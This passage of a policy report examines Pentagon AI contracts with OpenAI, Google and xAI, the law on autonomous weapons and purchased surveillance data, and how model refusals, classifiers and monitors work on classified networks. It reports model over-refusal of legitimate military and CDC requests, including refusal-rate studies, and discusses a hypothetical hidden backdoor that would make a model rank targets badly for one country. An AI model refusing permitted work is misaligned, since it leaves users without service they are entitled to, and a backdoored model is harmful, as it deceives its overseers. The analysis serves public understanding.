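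Michael's assurance on X that the Pentagon did not engage in any "unlawful domestic surveillance" (Axios, *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*, 2026) did not answer this criticism, because the critics were worried about lawful surveillance. Tech Policy Press wanted OpenAI to explain which forms of mass domestic surveillance it believed the law permitted. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, said that every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years "had a legal memo" approving it.

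The criticism fits the February text well, but the March amendment could go further than the law. If the law lets the Pentagon analyze purchased data about Americans, a promise not to use that data to track them adds a restriction. However, the new surveillance ban begins with "Consistent with applicable laws." That phrase may only confirm that the ban fits with the law, or it may limit the ban to what the law already forbids. Tillipman thought the contract's structure favored the narrower reading, under which the clause would add little.

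OpenAI also says that later changes in the law cannot loosen its limits, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today." The published clauses only partly support this. They give the date of the 2023 weapons directive, but the limit on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. Astral Codex Ten quoted OpenAI's national security lead as saying the company "intended" lawful use to mean lawful when the contract was signed. OpenAI's intent may not settle a dispute if the Pentagon disagrees.

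### OpenAI's case for its own safeguards

OpenAI's main reply is that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's. It says it has "full discretion" over its "safety stack," the technical controls around the model, and can update the classifiers that check how people use the model. OpenAI staff with security clearances are also supposed to be "in the loop." OpenAI contends that other companies weakened their models' guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies.

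Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so it had little chance of catching a breach of its limits. OpenAI would have a better chance if it can check for breaches and block requests on a classified system. But its limits are also narrower than Anthropic's broad bans.

OpenAI could set its software to enforce its public red lines, which are broader than the contract terms, and the software might then block a lawful request. Tillipman asked whether the lawful-use term or the company's safety stack would prevail in that case, which the published clauses do not specify. Mulligan wrote that the Pentagon had told OpenAI it could build the model however it wanted and choose which requests the model refused, as long as the company did not try to govern military operations through usage policies. But Tillipman thought Hegseth's January memorandum could reasonably apply to technical limits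 as well, although it mentions only "usage policy constraints."

Altman seemed to think the protection depended partly on OpenAI's bargaining power. He told staff at a meeting that he hoped having the best models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them." He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

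OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it, but as Tillipman noted, the forbidden use would already have happened by then. Ordinary procurement rules typically require a contractor to keep working during a dispute and seek compensation later. Those rules do not automatically apply here, because OpenAI's classified contract amends its 2025 prototype agreement, and the parties to such agreements negotiate their own dispute procedures. The published clauses do not include those procedures. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic may also make a supplier hesitate to withdraw, even if its contract allows it to.

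### What the released contract can settle

A version of OpenAI's agreement dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit, confirms that OpenAI is to place engineers with the military, including at the combatant commands that run US operations around the world. The engineers are to help government staff set up and use the system.

Engineers with that job may not be able to stop a forbidden use. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." OpenAI also promised to involve cleared safety researchers, who might have more say. A section headed "System Oversight" may describe their powers, but the government redacted all of it.

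Whether OpenAI agreed to supply models that rarely refuse requests remains partly unresolved. An earlier version of the contract described "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates," and a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number as that one. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported that a government lawyer confirmed the earlier version as the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI said the earlier version was only a draft, and a Pentagon spokesman said that no active contract with OpenAI contained the phrase.

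The denials are specific and consistent, so the phrase was probably removed. However, the 27 February version has the same heading for work on "Mission Models," and everything under it is redacted. The redacted text could still contain other wording that affects how often the models refuse.

A version dated 27 February also cannot show what became of the March amendment. Axios' sources said at the time that the parties had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company's public red lines were "reflected in our signed agreement." Without the full contract, outsiders cannot check whether the wording is as broad as Evans suggested or whether it includes the NSA exclusion.

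### Google's terms

Google signed its agreement on 27 April, according to a source cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed the deal, and Google said it had amended an existing contract. Most of the known details come from The Information, which cited a person familiar with the matter. Reuters said in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify them. However, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a source who separately confirmed the "all lawful use" term.

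The reported text lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose." It also states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. In The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Bullock said the "not intended for" wording means that such uses would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center at New York University said that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person between identifying a target and ordering an attack.

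The Information reported that Google proposed language during the negotiations to prevent both uses, and that its proposal on autonomous weapons covered targeting. The final wording, as reported, is weaker and does not mention targeting.

Google does not appear to have kept any enforceable right to object to a lawful use, since the contract does not give it "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making." The word "lawful" arguably lets Google object to illegal uses, but the company would have to learn about them first. More than 600 employees warned in an open letter that it could not do so if the work were classified.

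Google can still turn down new projects. Tom's Hardware reported that in February the company left a Pentagon prize contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Google spokesperson said the company's government work includes logistics, translation and cybersecurity, but the lawful-use term does not limit the Pentagon to those uses.

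Like Google, OpenAI does not claim a veto over operations. Their agreements differ mainly in who controls the safety software. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, and Bullock told Nolan that the company would have to remove a safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind scientist who spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal, complained that it contained "aspirational language with no legal restrictions."

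Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, considered Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that the rest might undermine its assurances.

### xAI's terms

Less is known about xAI's agreement. Axios reported that xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard, but no specific limits on surveillance or weapons have become public. Altman, a competitor, was guessing when he predicted that xAI would do whatever the Pentagon wanted. Axios also reported that xAI was bidding in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, which suggests that it was open to such work but does not reveal the terms of its classified contract.

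The Intercept found no oversight section like OpenAI's in the documents it had received about Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that their classified agreements differ from OpenAI's, because the government had not yet released either one.

### The terms compared

Michael wanted every company on "the same exact terms." OpenAI, xAI and Google appear to have given him much the same permission, but in contracts that are not identical. For comparison, the table also includes the terms that had covered Claude.

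| Company | Date | Lawful-use term | Stated limits | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (earlier terms) | In force in February 2026 | None; Anthropic refused it | No mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic, by protesting or ending supply, but it could not see the military's prompts |
| xAI | Reported 23 February 2026 | "All lawful use" | None made public | Unknown |
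| OpenAI | 27 February 2026; new wording announced 2 March | "All lawful purposes" | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control; no intentional domestic surveillance, including through purchased data; no use by the NSA and similar agencies without a new agreement | OpenAI, through its safety software and possibly by ending the contract; unclear who prevails if the software blocks a lawful use |
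| Google | 27 April 2026 | "Any lawful government purpose" | Wording that discourages mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight | Probably nobody, on Bullock's reading; Google has no veto and must adjust its filters on request |

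## What does "lawful" already rule out?

The law is too loose to replace a company's own limits on the two uses Anthropic refused, though the Pentagon's case for "any lawful use" relies on it to do so. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy that allows them after a review, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The law of armed conflict is harder to change but does not ban such weapons by name. Surveillance law tightly restricts wiretapping Americans but places few limits on the government buying data about them.

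### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The current public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

The directive does not define "appropriate." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that called it "a flexible term," because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise human judgment by deciding when, where and why to send out a weapon that then picks its own targets, so a person does not have to approve each shot.

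The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, which can include a "specific target group" such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and able to stop it.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. At the first stage, the three are the Pentagon's policy chief, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering, a post held by Emil Michael. They check the testing plans, the risks to people and objects that are not targets, and a preliminary legal review.

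Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are supervised autonomous systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles, as long as they fire at objects and not people. The exemption for defending bases is close to the missile-defense case that Michael put to Amodei. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need," but not the rule on human judgment or the general duty to test the weapon.

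A Pentagon official went further in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." The directive does not use the phrase "in the loop," and it sets out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that attack without further human input. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected the same misunderstanding of the 2012 version.

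The official may have been describing current practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* found no reports that the US military had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct Pentagon statement that it had not.

The directive is a poor fit for the way the military uses language models. It covers weapon systems, so planning software may fall outside it. If the program that ranks the officer's forty sites counts as part of a weapon system, it is probably semi-autonomous, because the directive puts prioritizing targets in that category. The three officials would not have to review the program in either case, but they would have to review a system that let the model strike the sites by itself, unless the system qualified for an exemption or a waiver.

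A weapon's category can also change during an attack. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether a person still selected the targets.

### Whether the directive changed in 2026

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until about 3 September, to update it and required him to review it every year after that. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. No new version appears to have been made public by early December, although the Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees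 within 30 days of any change.

A new revision would not necessarily weaken the policy. Michael Horowitz, the former official who oversaw the 2023 update, told NOTUS that he was not very worried, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the Pentagon would move too fast and wrote to Hegseth to ask what the new revision would include. He had not received an answer when NOTUS published its report in June.

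The Pentagon can adopt the new text, whatever it contains, without a vote in Congress. OpenAI's contract cites the 2023 version by date. A Senate committee's draft defense bill would write the human judgment standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would make the standard harder to drop but no more precise. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

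### The law of armed conflict

The Pentagon cannot rewrite the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how states may fight. Three duties under that law matter most here. Suppose the model puts a warehouse near the top of the officer's list and labels it a missile depot.

- Distinction: US forces may attack the warehouse only if it is a military objective. If it holds grain for civilians, they may not.
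- Proportionality: Even if it holds missiles, they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians, perhaps in the apartment block next door, would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precaution: The people planning the attack must do what is feasible to confirm what the warehouse is and to limit civilian harm, for example by checking a recent image or waiting until the street is empty.

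These duties would make it unlawful to send an autonomous weapon into a crowded city if the weapon could not tell soldiers from civilians. If Amodei is right that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, the law may already forbid many of the uses that Anthropic's ban covered. This is probably the Pentagon's best argument that the ban was unnecessary.

But the law does not forbid autonomous weapons as a class. A weapon that targets warships on the open sea raises fewer legal problems than one that targets fighters in a town, and it might be lawful. The US government has argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. The Congressional Research Service notes that about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations want a ban, partly because they doubt that such weapons can meet the duties of distinction and proportionality. Under "any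 lawful use," the Pentagon's own lawyers would be the first to decide whether a particular weapon meets those duties.

The law also judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a terrible mistake is not always a violation. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled a military facility because of outdated data, according to NOTUS. Whether such a strike breaks the law depends partly on what checks were feasible, and when the target file is secret, outsiders can seldom tell.

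AI makes that question harder because it can produce targets quickly. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that the technology may outpace people's ability to verify what it proposes (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The duty of precaution does not set a minimum time for checking each target.

### What surveillance law covers

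OpenAI wrote when it announced its classified contract that the Pentagon "considers mass domestic surveillance illegal." For some kinds of surveillance, that is correct. Four sets of rules do most of the work:

- The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The government usually needs a warrant to search someone's home or listen to their calls.
- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, generally requires an order from a special court before the government wiretaps someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes.
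- Executive Order 12333, which dates from 1981, governs intelligence work that FISA does not cover, including much collection abroad. It does not require a court's approval, and a president can amend it.
- The Pentagon's Manual 5240.01, issued in 2016, tells its intelligence staff when they may collect, keep and share information about Americans.

If the NSA recorded domestic phone calls without court orders and had a model summarize them, it would be breaking the law.

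The same rules let the government acquire many Americans' messages indirectly. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a court brief the two privacy groups filed in support of Anthropic, describes how. Section 702 of FISA lets the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The government had nearly 300,000 such targets, and it could keep Americans' messages to them for years and search those messages without a warrant. Press reports from 2013 said the NSA was collecting almost 5 billion phone location records a day under Executive Order 12333, some of them from Americans' phones.

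### The gap for purchased data

Companies known as data brokers compile and sell the information that apps and websites collect about their users, and the Pentagon is a customer. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Pentagon, acknowledged in January 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Special Operations Command bought a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Several parts of the Pentagon, including the NSA, have bought access to internet traffic records that can reveal which sites a person visits.

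The ACLU and CDT have taken a side in this dispute, but their account of the purchases draws partly on government memos and letters. They explain that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what the government can demand from phone and internet companies but does not apply to data brokers. FISA does not explicitly cover purchases either, and the Pentagon maintains that it does not apply to them.

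That leaves the Fourth Amendment. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that it did not protect some records people had shared with a company, such as a bank. The court limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018, ruling that police needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company.

The DIA calls *Carpenter* a narrow decision that does not address purchases or national security. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, has suggested other reasons the ruling may not apply, for example that a broker can consent to the sale on its own. The agencies have a point, since the police in *Carpenter* demanded the records rather than buying them. But the court was troubled by how cheaply the government could reconstruct anyone's past movements from a database that covers everyone, and purchased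 data allows the same. The Supreme Court had not settled the question when the brief was filed in March 2026.

The Pentagon's manual adds few restrictions. It lets staff intentionally collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe it is necessary for one of the department's functions. The Pentagon counts anything the public can buy as publicly available.

An official could fairly reply that advertisers and foreign governments can buy the same records, so a ban would leave the US military knowing less than its rivals. That is a reason to allow some purchases, but it does not settle what the military should be allowed to do with the data afterward.

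### A worked example

Suppose the DIA wants to know whom a suspected foreign spy has been meeting in Columbus, Ohio.

1. The agency buys six months of location records for tens of thousands of phones in the city. The records have no names attached. The Stored Communications Act does not apply to the broker, and on the Pentagon's reading neither does FISA. The manual asks only whether the agency reasonably believes it needs the data. No rule clearly stops the purchase, though a court could decide that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant.

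2. Analysts search the records for phones that were often near the suspect's, and find 300. The DIA's policy requires its own officials to approve searches of American location data. They could refuse, but the analysts do not need a judge's permission.

3. The agency asks a model to name the owners. The model looks at where each phone spends the night and matches the address to other records. None of the statutes above specifically restricts this. The Fourth Amendment objection is stronger here than at the first step, because the government is now tracking identifiable people. A federal appeals court wrote in 2021 that a few location points are almost always enough to identify someone. On the agencies' narrow reading of *Carpenter*, however, they can still go ahead.

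4. The model adds web browsing records and social media posts, and writes a profile of each person: where they work, where they worship, whom they see. The manual's rules on information about Americans should plainly apply by now, but they again turn mostly on whether the agency needs the information. Choosing people because of their religion or politics would raise serious First Amendment problems. Here the agency chose them because of where their phones had been, and learned the rest along the way.

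5. The agency wants to act on the profiles. The law becomes much stricter at this point. Wiretapping one of the 300 would generally require a court order, and the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 limits the military's role in enforcing civilian law. Neither rule necessarily stops the agency from passing a profile to the FBI.

The DIA could therefore hold profiles of 300 people, identified by name, before having to justify anything to a judge, even though most of them had only lived or worked near a suspect. It would be relying on its own lawyers' reading of the Fourth Amendment, which a court might reject.

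None of these legal gaps depends on AI, but without a model the profiles could have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months. With a model, the agency could profile everyone in the data as easily as the 300. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would probably have covered profiling the whole city. It is less clear whether the ban covered profiling the 300, because "mass" has no obvious threshold.

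### Courts, inspectors general and Congress

The best reply to this criticism is that the law has better enforcers than a software supplier. Courts can strike down a program, inspectors general can read secret files, and Congress can cut off funding, while Anthropic could not see the military's prompts. But courts, inspectors general and Congress all have more trouble policing classified work than ordinary government activity.

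To sue, people generally have to show that the government's conduct affected them, and the 300 people in Columbus would not know that their profiles existed. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or was certain to do so. The court that Congress set up under FISA can review secret programs, but an agency that believes FISA does not cover its purchases has no reason to submit them for review.

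Oversight eventually stopped the NSA's phone records program, but only after a leak. Congress had allowed the government to obtain business records "relevant" to an intelligence investigation. For nearly a decade, the government secretly interpreted that word to cover records of virtually every phone call in the United States, and judges on the FISA court approved. The public found out in 2013 only because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the evidence. Two years later, an appeals court ruled the program unlawful and Congress ended it.

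Inspectors general are better placed to find a secret program. They can question staff and report problems to Congress, but they cannot order an agency to stop, and a president can remove them, as Trump did with the Pentagon's in January 2025. They also look mainly for waste and broken rules, so an inspector general who discovered the Columbus project might conclude that it followed every rule the agency recognized.

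Congress has done more to monitor autonomous weapons. It requires the Pentagon to give notice of changes to Directive 3000.09, report each waiver, and submit a yearly report through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. This gives the defense committees a reasonable chance of noticing a major change, even if the public never sees the reports.

Congress has done more to expose military purchases of Americans' data than to restrict them. Letters that Senator Ron Wyden obtained from Pentagon officials in 2023 confirmed that military intelligence agencies bought Americans' location and internet records. More than two years later, the ACLU and CDT wrote that federal statutes still did not prohibit the purchases.

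The June memorandum added no limits on lawful surveillance either. The White House told national security agencies not to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and said the memorandum created no rights enforceable in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a response from the privacy group EPIC, called the memorandum's commitment to constitutional rights "lip service." The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on.

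## What safeguards stay inside the models?

A model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it even on a classified network the developer cannot see. Filters and monitoring work there only if someone inside the network runs them. So even under a contract that allows any lawful use, a model's responses to an officer depend on how the developer trained it.

### How the safeguards work

A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of text, which teaches it to write plausibly about almost anything. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good responses, or grades its answers and adjusts it toward the ones that score well. If the examples include refusals to explain how to make nerve gas, the model becomes likely to refuse that request and similar ones.

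This training gives the model a learned tendency to refuse, not a list of forbidden topics that an engineer can look up and edit. The tendency can spread to harmless requests, so an Army medic who asks how nerve agents stop a person's breathing may get the same refusal as a would-be poisoner. Because the tendency is part of the model file, it works without any connection to the company.

A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads a request, an answer or both and gives a score estimating how harmful they are. Other software can block the exchange if the score is above a set threshold. A classifier can run on a classified network, but someone there has to install it, set the threshold and update it when users find ways around it. A company without access to the network cannot do any of this after delivery.

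Monitoring after the fact uses software to record requests, answers or scores, which people review later. It is better suited than a filter to catching misuse spread over many innocent-looking requests, such as ten thousand requests that each ask for a profile of a different person. But it comes too late to stop the first requests, and on a classified network the reviewers need security clearances and permission to read the records.

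### What Claude Gov has

Claude Gov has weaker safeguards than the commercial product, according to Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Commercial Claude has software that detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes step in. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that only scores how risky each prompt looks. It cannot block a prompt or change Claude's answer, and Anthropic never receives the scores.

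Suppose the officer with the list of forty sites connects Claude Gov to a weapon and tells it to choose a target and fire. The monitor might record a very high score, but Lin did not identify who, if anyone, reviewed the scores. Claude would still receive the instruction, and only its training could lead it to refuse. Anthropic would not find out either way.

Anthropic's bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans were therefore, in Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce technically. Building the bans into the model would have been difficult anyway. Whether a weapon is fully autonomous depends on what happens after the model answers. The request to rank the forty sites can be worded the same way whether an officer will check the ranking or a program will send the first entry straight to a missile battery. A request to profile one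 person also looks the same whether it is the only one or one of a million. A model that refused all such requests would also refuse a lot of work that Anthropic allowed.

Claude's general training could still cause refusals in these areas. The D.C. Circuit quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that Claude learns to respect values "such as individual privacy and political freedom." This training might lead Claude to refuse some surveillance requests, but not reliably enough to enforce a ban. It could also lead Claude to refuse legitimate requests, which was the Pentagon's concern.

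### OpenAI's classifiers

OpenAI says the classifiers it runs under its classified agreement will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its red lines. If these classifiers can block requests, they differ from Claude Gov's monitor, which cannot.

OpenAI's use of classifiers requires much more access than Anthropic had. OpenAI has to get new classifiers onto the classified network, and people with clearances must be able to review the results. OpenAI's announcement mentions cleared staff but does not explain how either step works. The classifiers would also have trouble detecting whether a ranking will go to an officer or a missile battery, unless they have data on how the rest of the system uses it.

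### Is there a "kill switch"?

Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company said in an April court filing that it has no "kill switch" for a deployed copy of Claude. The government eventually stopped disputing this, and its account of the danger changed in stages.

On 17 March, Emil Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A second declaration a week later discussed only the risk from model updates. By summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the danger was a "poisoned" new version of Claude.

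Michael had also warned of "drift," meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. This cannot happen to a deployed copy, because it does not change on its own, but the copy can become outdated. For example, someone would have to give a copy trained in 2025 information about a missile an enemy introduced in 2026.

The Pentagon will eventually need new versions of the models, and Anthropic decides how to train them. The D.C. Circuit made this point in response to Anthropic's denial that it had a kill switch. Bot Mutiny quotes the court as writing that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber."

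Anthropic could openly train the next version of Claude to refuse targeting work. It could also cause new refusals by accident while trying to improve something else. In theory, it could train in a hidden fault, such as one that made Claude rank targets badly only when a prompt mentioned a particular country.

The Pentagon's tests would probably reveal widespread refusals, because the testers use prompts that resemble real work. A hidden fault would be harder to find, because testers can try only a small share of possible prompts and cannot read a model as they would ordinary code. The government was right that this opacity creates a risk.

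But Lin noted that the government offered no evidence that the existing tests were inadequate and did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic technology already in use had found tampering. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version, so it can keep the old one while it investigates. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so replacing it with a competitor's model would not remove the technical risk. The government's remaining objection was its distrust of Anthropic, and the two courts disagreed about whether the law let the Pentagon exclude the company.

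OpenAI may have more power over a live system than Anthropic did. If it can update its classifiers whenever it likes, it could quickly start blocking a type of request without training a new model. The Pentagon could prevent that by requiring its approval for each update, but then OpenAI would have less control over its safeguards than its announcement suggests.

### The CDC's refused prompts

The best-documented case of Claude's safeguards getting in the way of government work is from 2025, when the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin does not specify what the CDC had asked. A plausible explanation is that its staff asked about dangerous germs, which a disease agency has to study but a model trained not to help with biological weapons may refuse to discuss. A safeguard meant for the general public can easily block a specialist's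 legitimate question, because an epidemiologist and a terrorist could ask the same thing about how a virus spreads.

The public account doesn't explain whether the fix involved changing the model, the filters or the CDC's access. The fix took some time. In an email exchange with the Pentagon that began in December, Anthropic described the problem as "now almost resolved."

Lin found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had restricted the model maliciously or carelessly, or that the CDC was unhappy with the solution. The incident is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic might sabotage a customer, but it better supports the Pentagon's practical complaint, because the CDC apparently discovered the limits while using the model. A public health agency can usually wait for a fix, but an officer planning a strike for that night may not be able to.

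### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon tried to deal with refusals through the disputed clause in its OpenAI contract on "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates." The version The Intercept obtained lists testing and refining these models among OpenAI's deliverables and describes the models as "designed for national security use cases."

The Intercept had asked the Pentagon only for final, signed contracts and told it to leave out drafts. None of the documents it received was marked as a draft. The government's lawyer withdrew the confirmation that this version was the signed contract, but only after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in Michael's office, suggested there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the real contract. He promised a full explanation, then stopped responding. Days later, the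 lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow at some point.

OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the current contract contains the phrase, and a clerical mistake is believable given the government's confused handling of the request. But OpenAI says it rejected wording the Pentagon had proposed, which confirms that the Pentagon asked for such models.

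It is less clear what the Pentagon wanted the models to answer. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards." It could also describe a model that answers ordinary military questions but still refuses to help with something like a biological weapon. The Pentagon had a reason to want at least the ordinary questions answered, because the consumer version of ChatGPT refused when someone asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. The officer with the forty sites would probably get the same response.

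### How often models refuse military questions

Two studies from 2026 measured how often AI models refuse military questions and got very different results. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 publicly available models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans, one of whom had served 20 years in the Special Forces. The veterans wrote realistic, common questions that they thought a model might treat as unsafe.

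The researchers searched each response for phrases such as "I can't." When they found one, they used another model to check whether the response was a refusal, a vague or evasive answer (a "deflection"), or a statement that the tested model lacked the information. They counted blank responses separately because these probably came from filters running alongside the model, which are easier to change than trained refusals. The table gives results for some of the models, as percentages of the veterans' questions.

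| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
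| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A company's contract terms are a poor guide to how its models behave. The two Claude models answered roughly ten times as many questions as OpenAI's GPT 5.2, although Anthropic was the company the Pentagon excluded. xAI had accepted "all lawful use," yet Grok 4.1 Fast refused most of the questions when it reasoned before answering.

Deflections may cause more trouble than might be expected from their number. An officer notices a refusal immediately and can try something else, but may mistake a vague answer for a complete one. The study may also have undercounted deflections, because it would have counted any that lacked the listed phrases as answers.

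The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if ordinary ones look unsuitable. But they reported that one of their own models, built on an open OpenAI model and tuned for military work, refused 96.7 percent of the questions, compared with 97.0 percent for the original. Training a model for military tasks therefore does not necessarily make it refuse them much less often.

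The questions themselves are a larger weakness. The veterans chose ones that models were likely to refuse, so the percentages do not show how often a model would refuse in ordinary work. The researchers have also kept the questions private, so outsiders cannot judge whether the models should have answered. The study covered public models, not Claude Gov or the versions OpenAI supplies for classified work, and the companies have since released newer models.

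*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement (which tell troops when they may use force) and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. One question describes a strike likely to kill 15 civilians and asks what the main legal constraint is. No model refused more than 1.7 percent of the questions, and several refused none. The best models chose the right answer about 95 percent of the time.

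The two studies' refusal rates differ mostly because their questions differed. Johns and colleagues tested whether models knew the rules and screened out violent wording to avoid setting off safety filters. Even so, words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some of the few refusals. DeepSeek R1, which both teams tested, refused 1.3 percent of the questions about rules and 25.8 percent of the veterans' questions.

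A contractual promise of "minimal refusal rates" would mean very little unless the contract specified the questions used to measure them. A model that rarely refuses questions about the law of war could still refuse much of the work officers want it to do.

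## Could the Pentagon lawfully label Anthropic a supply chain risk?

As of early December 2026, the courts have said the Pentagon could lawfully label Anthropic a supply chain risk under one law but not under another. Hegseth made a formal finding under each law on 3 March, four days after announcing the result on X. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems and networks within 180 days. The order also applied to defense contractors and required officials to write the ban into current and future contracts. Judge Lin dates the order to 5 March, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the D.C. Circuit's opinion dates it to 6 March.

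Both findings relied largely on a four-page memorandum Emil Michael wrote on 2 March. Michael argued that Anthropic's terms, its conduct in the talks and its statements to the press had turned the company from a manageable business problem into an "unacceptable national security threat."

### Two laws and two courts

Section 3252 dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalized technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA, is broader. Both laws cover contracts and subcontracts but define the risk differently.

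| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Covered information technology and the data on it |
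| What the Pentagon must find | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
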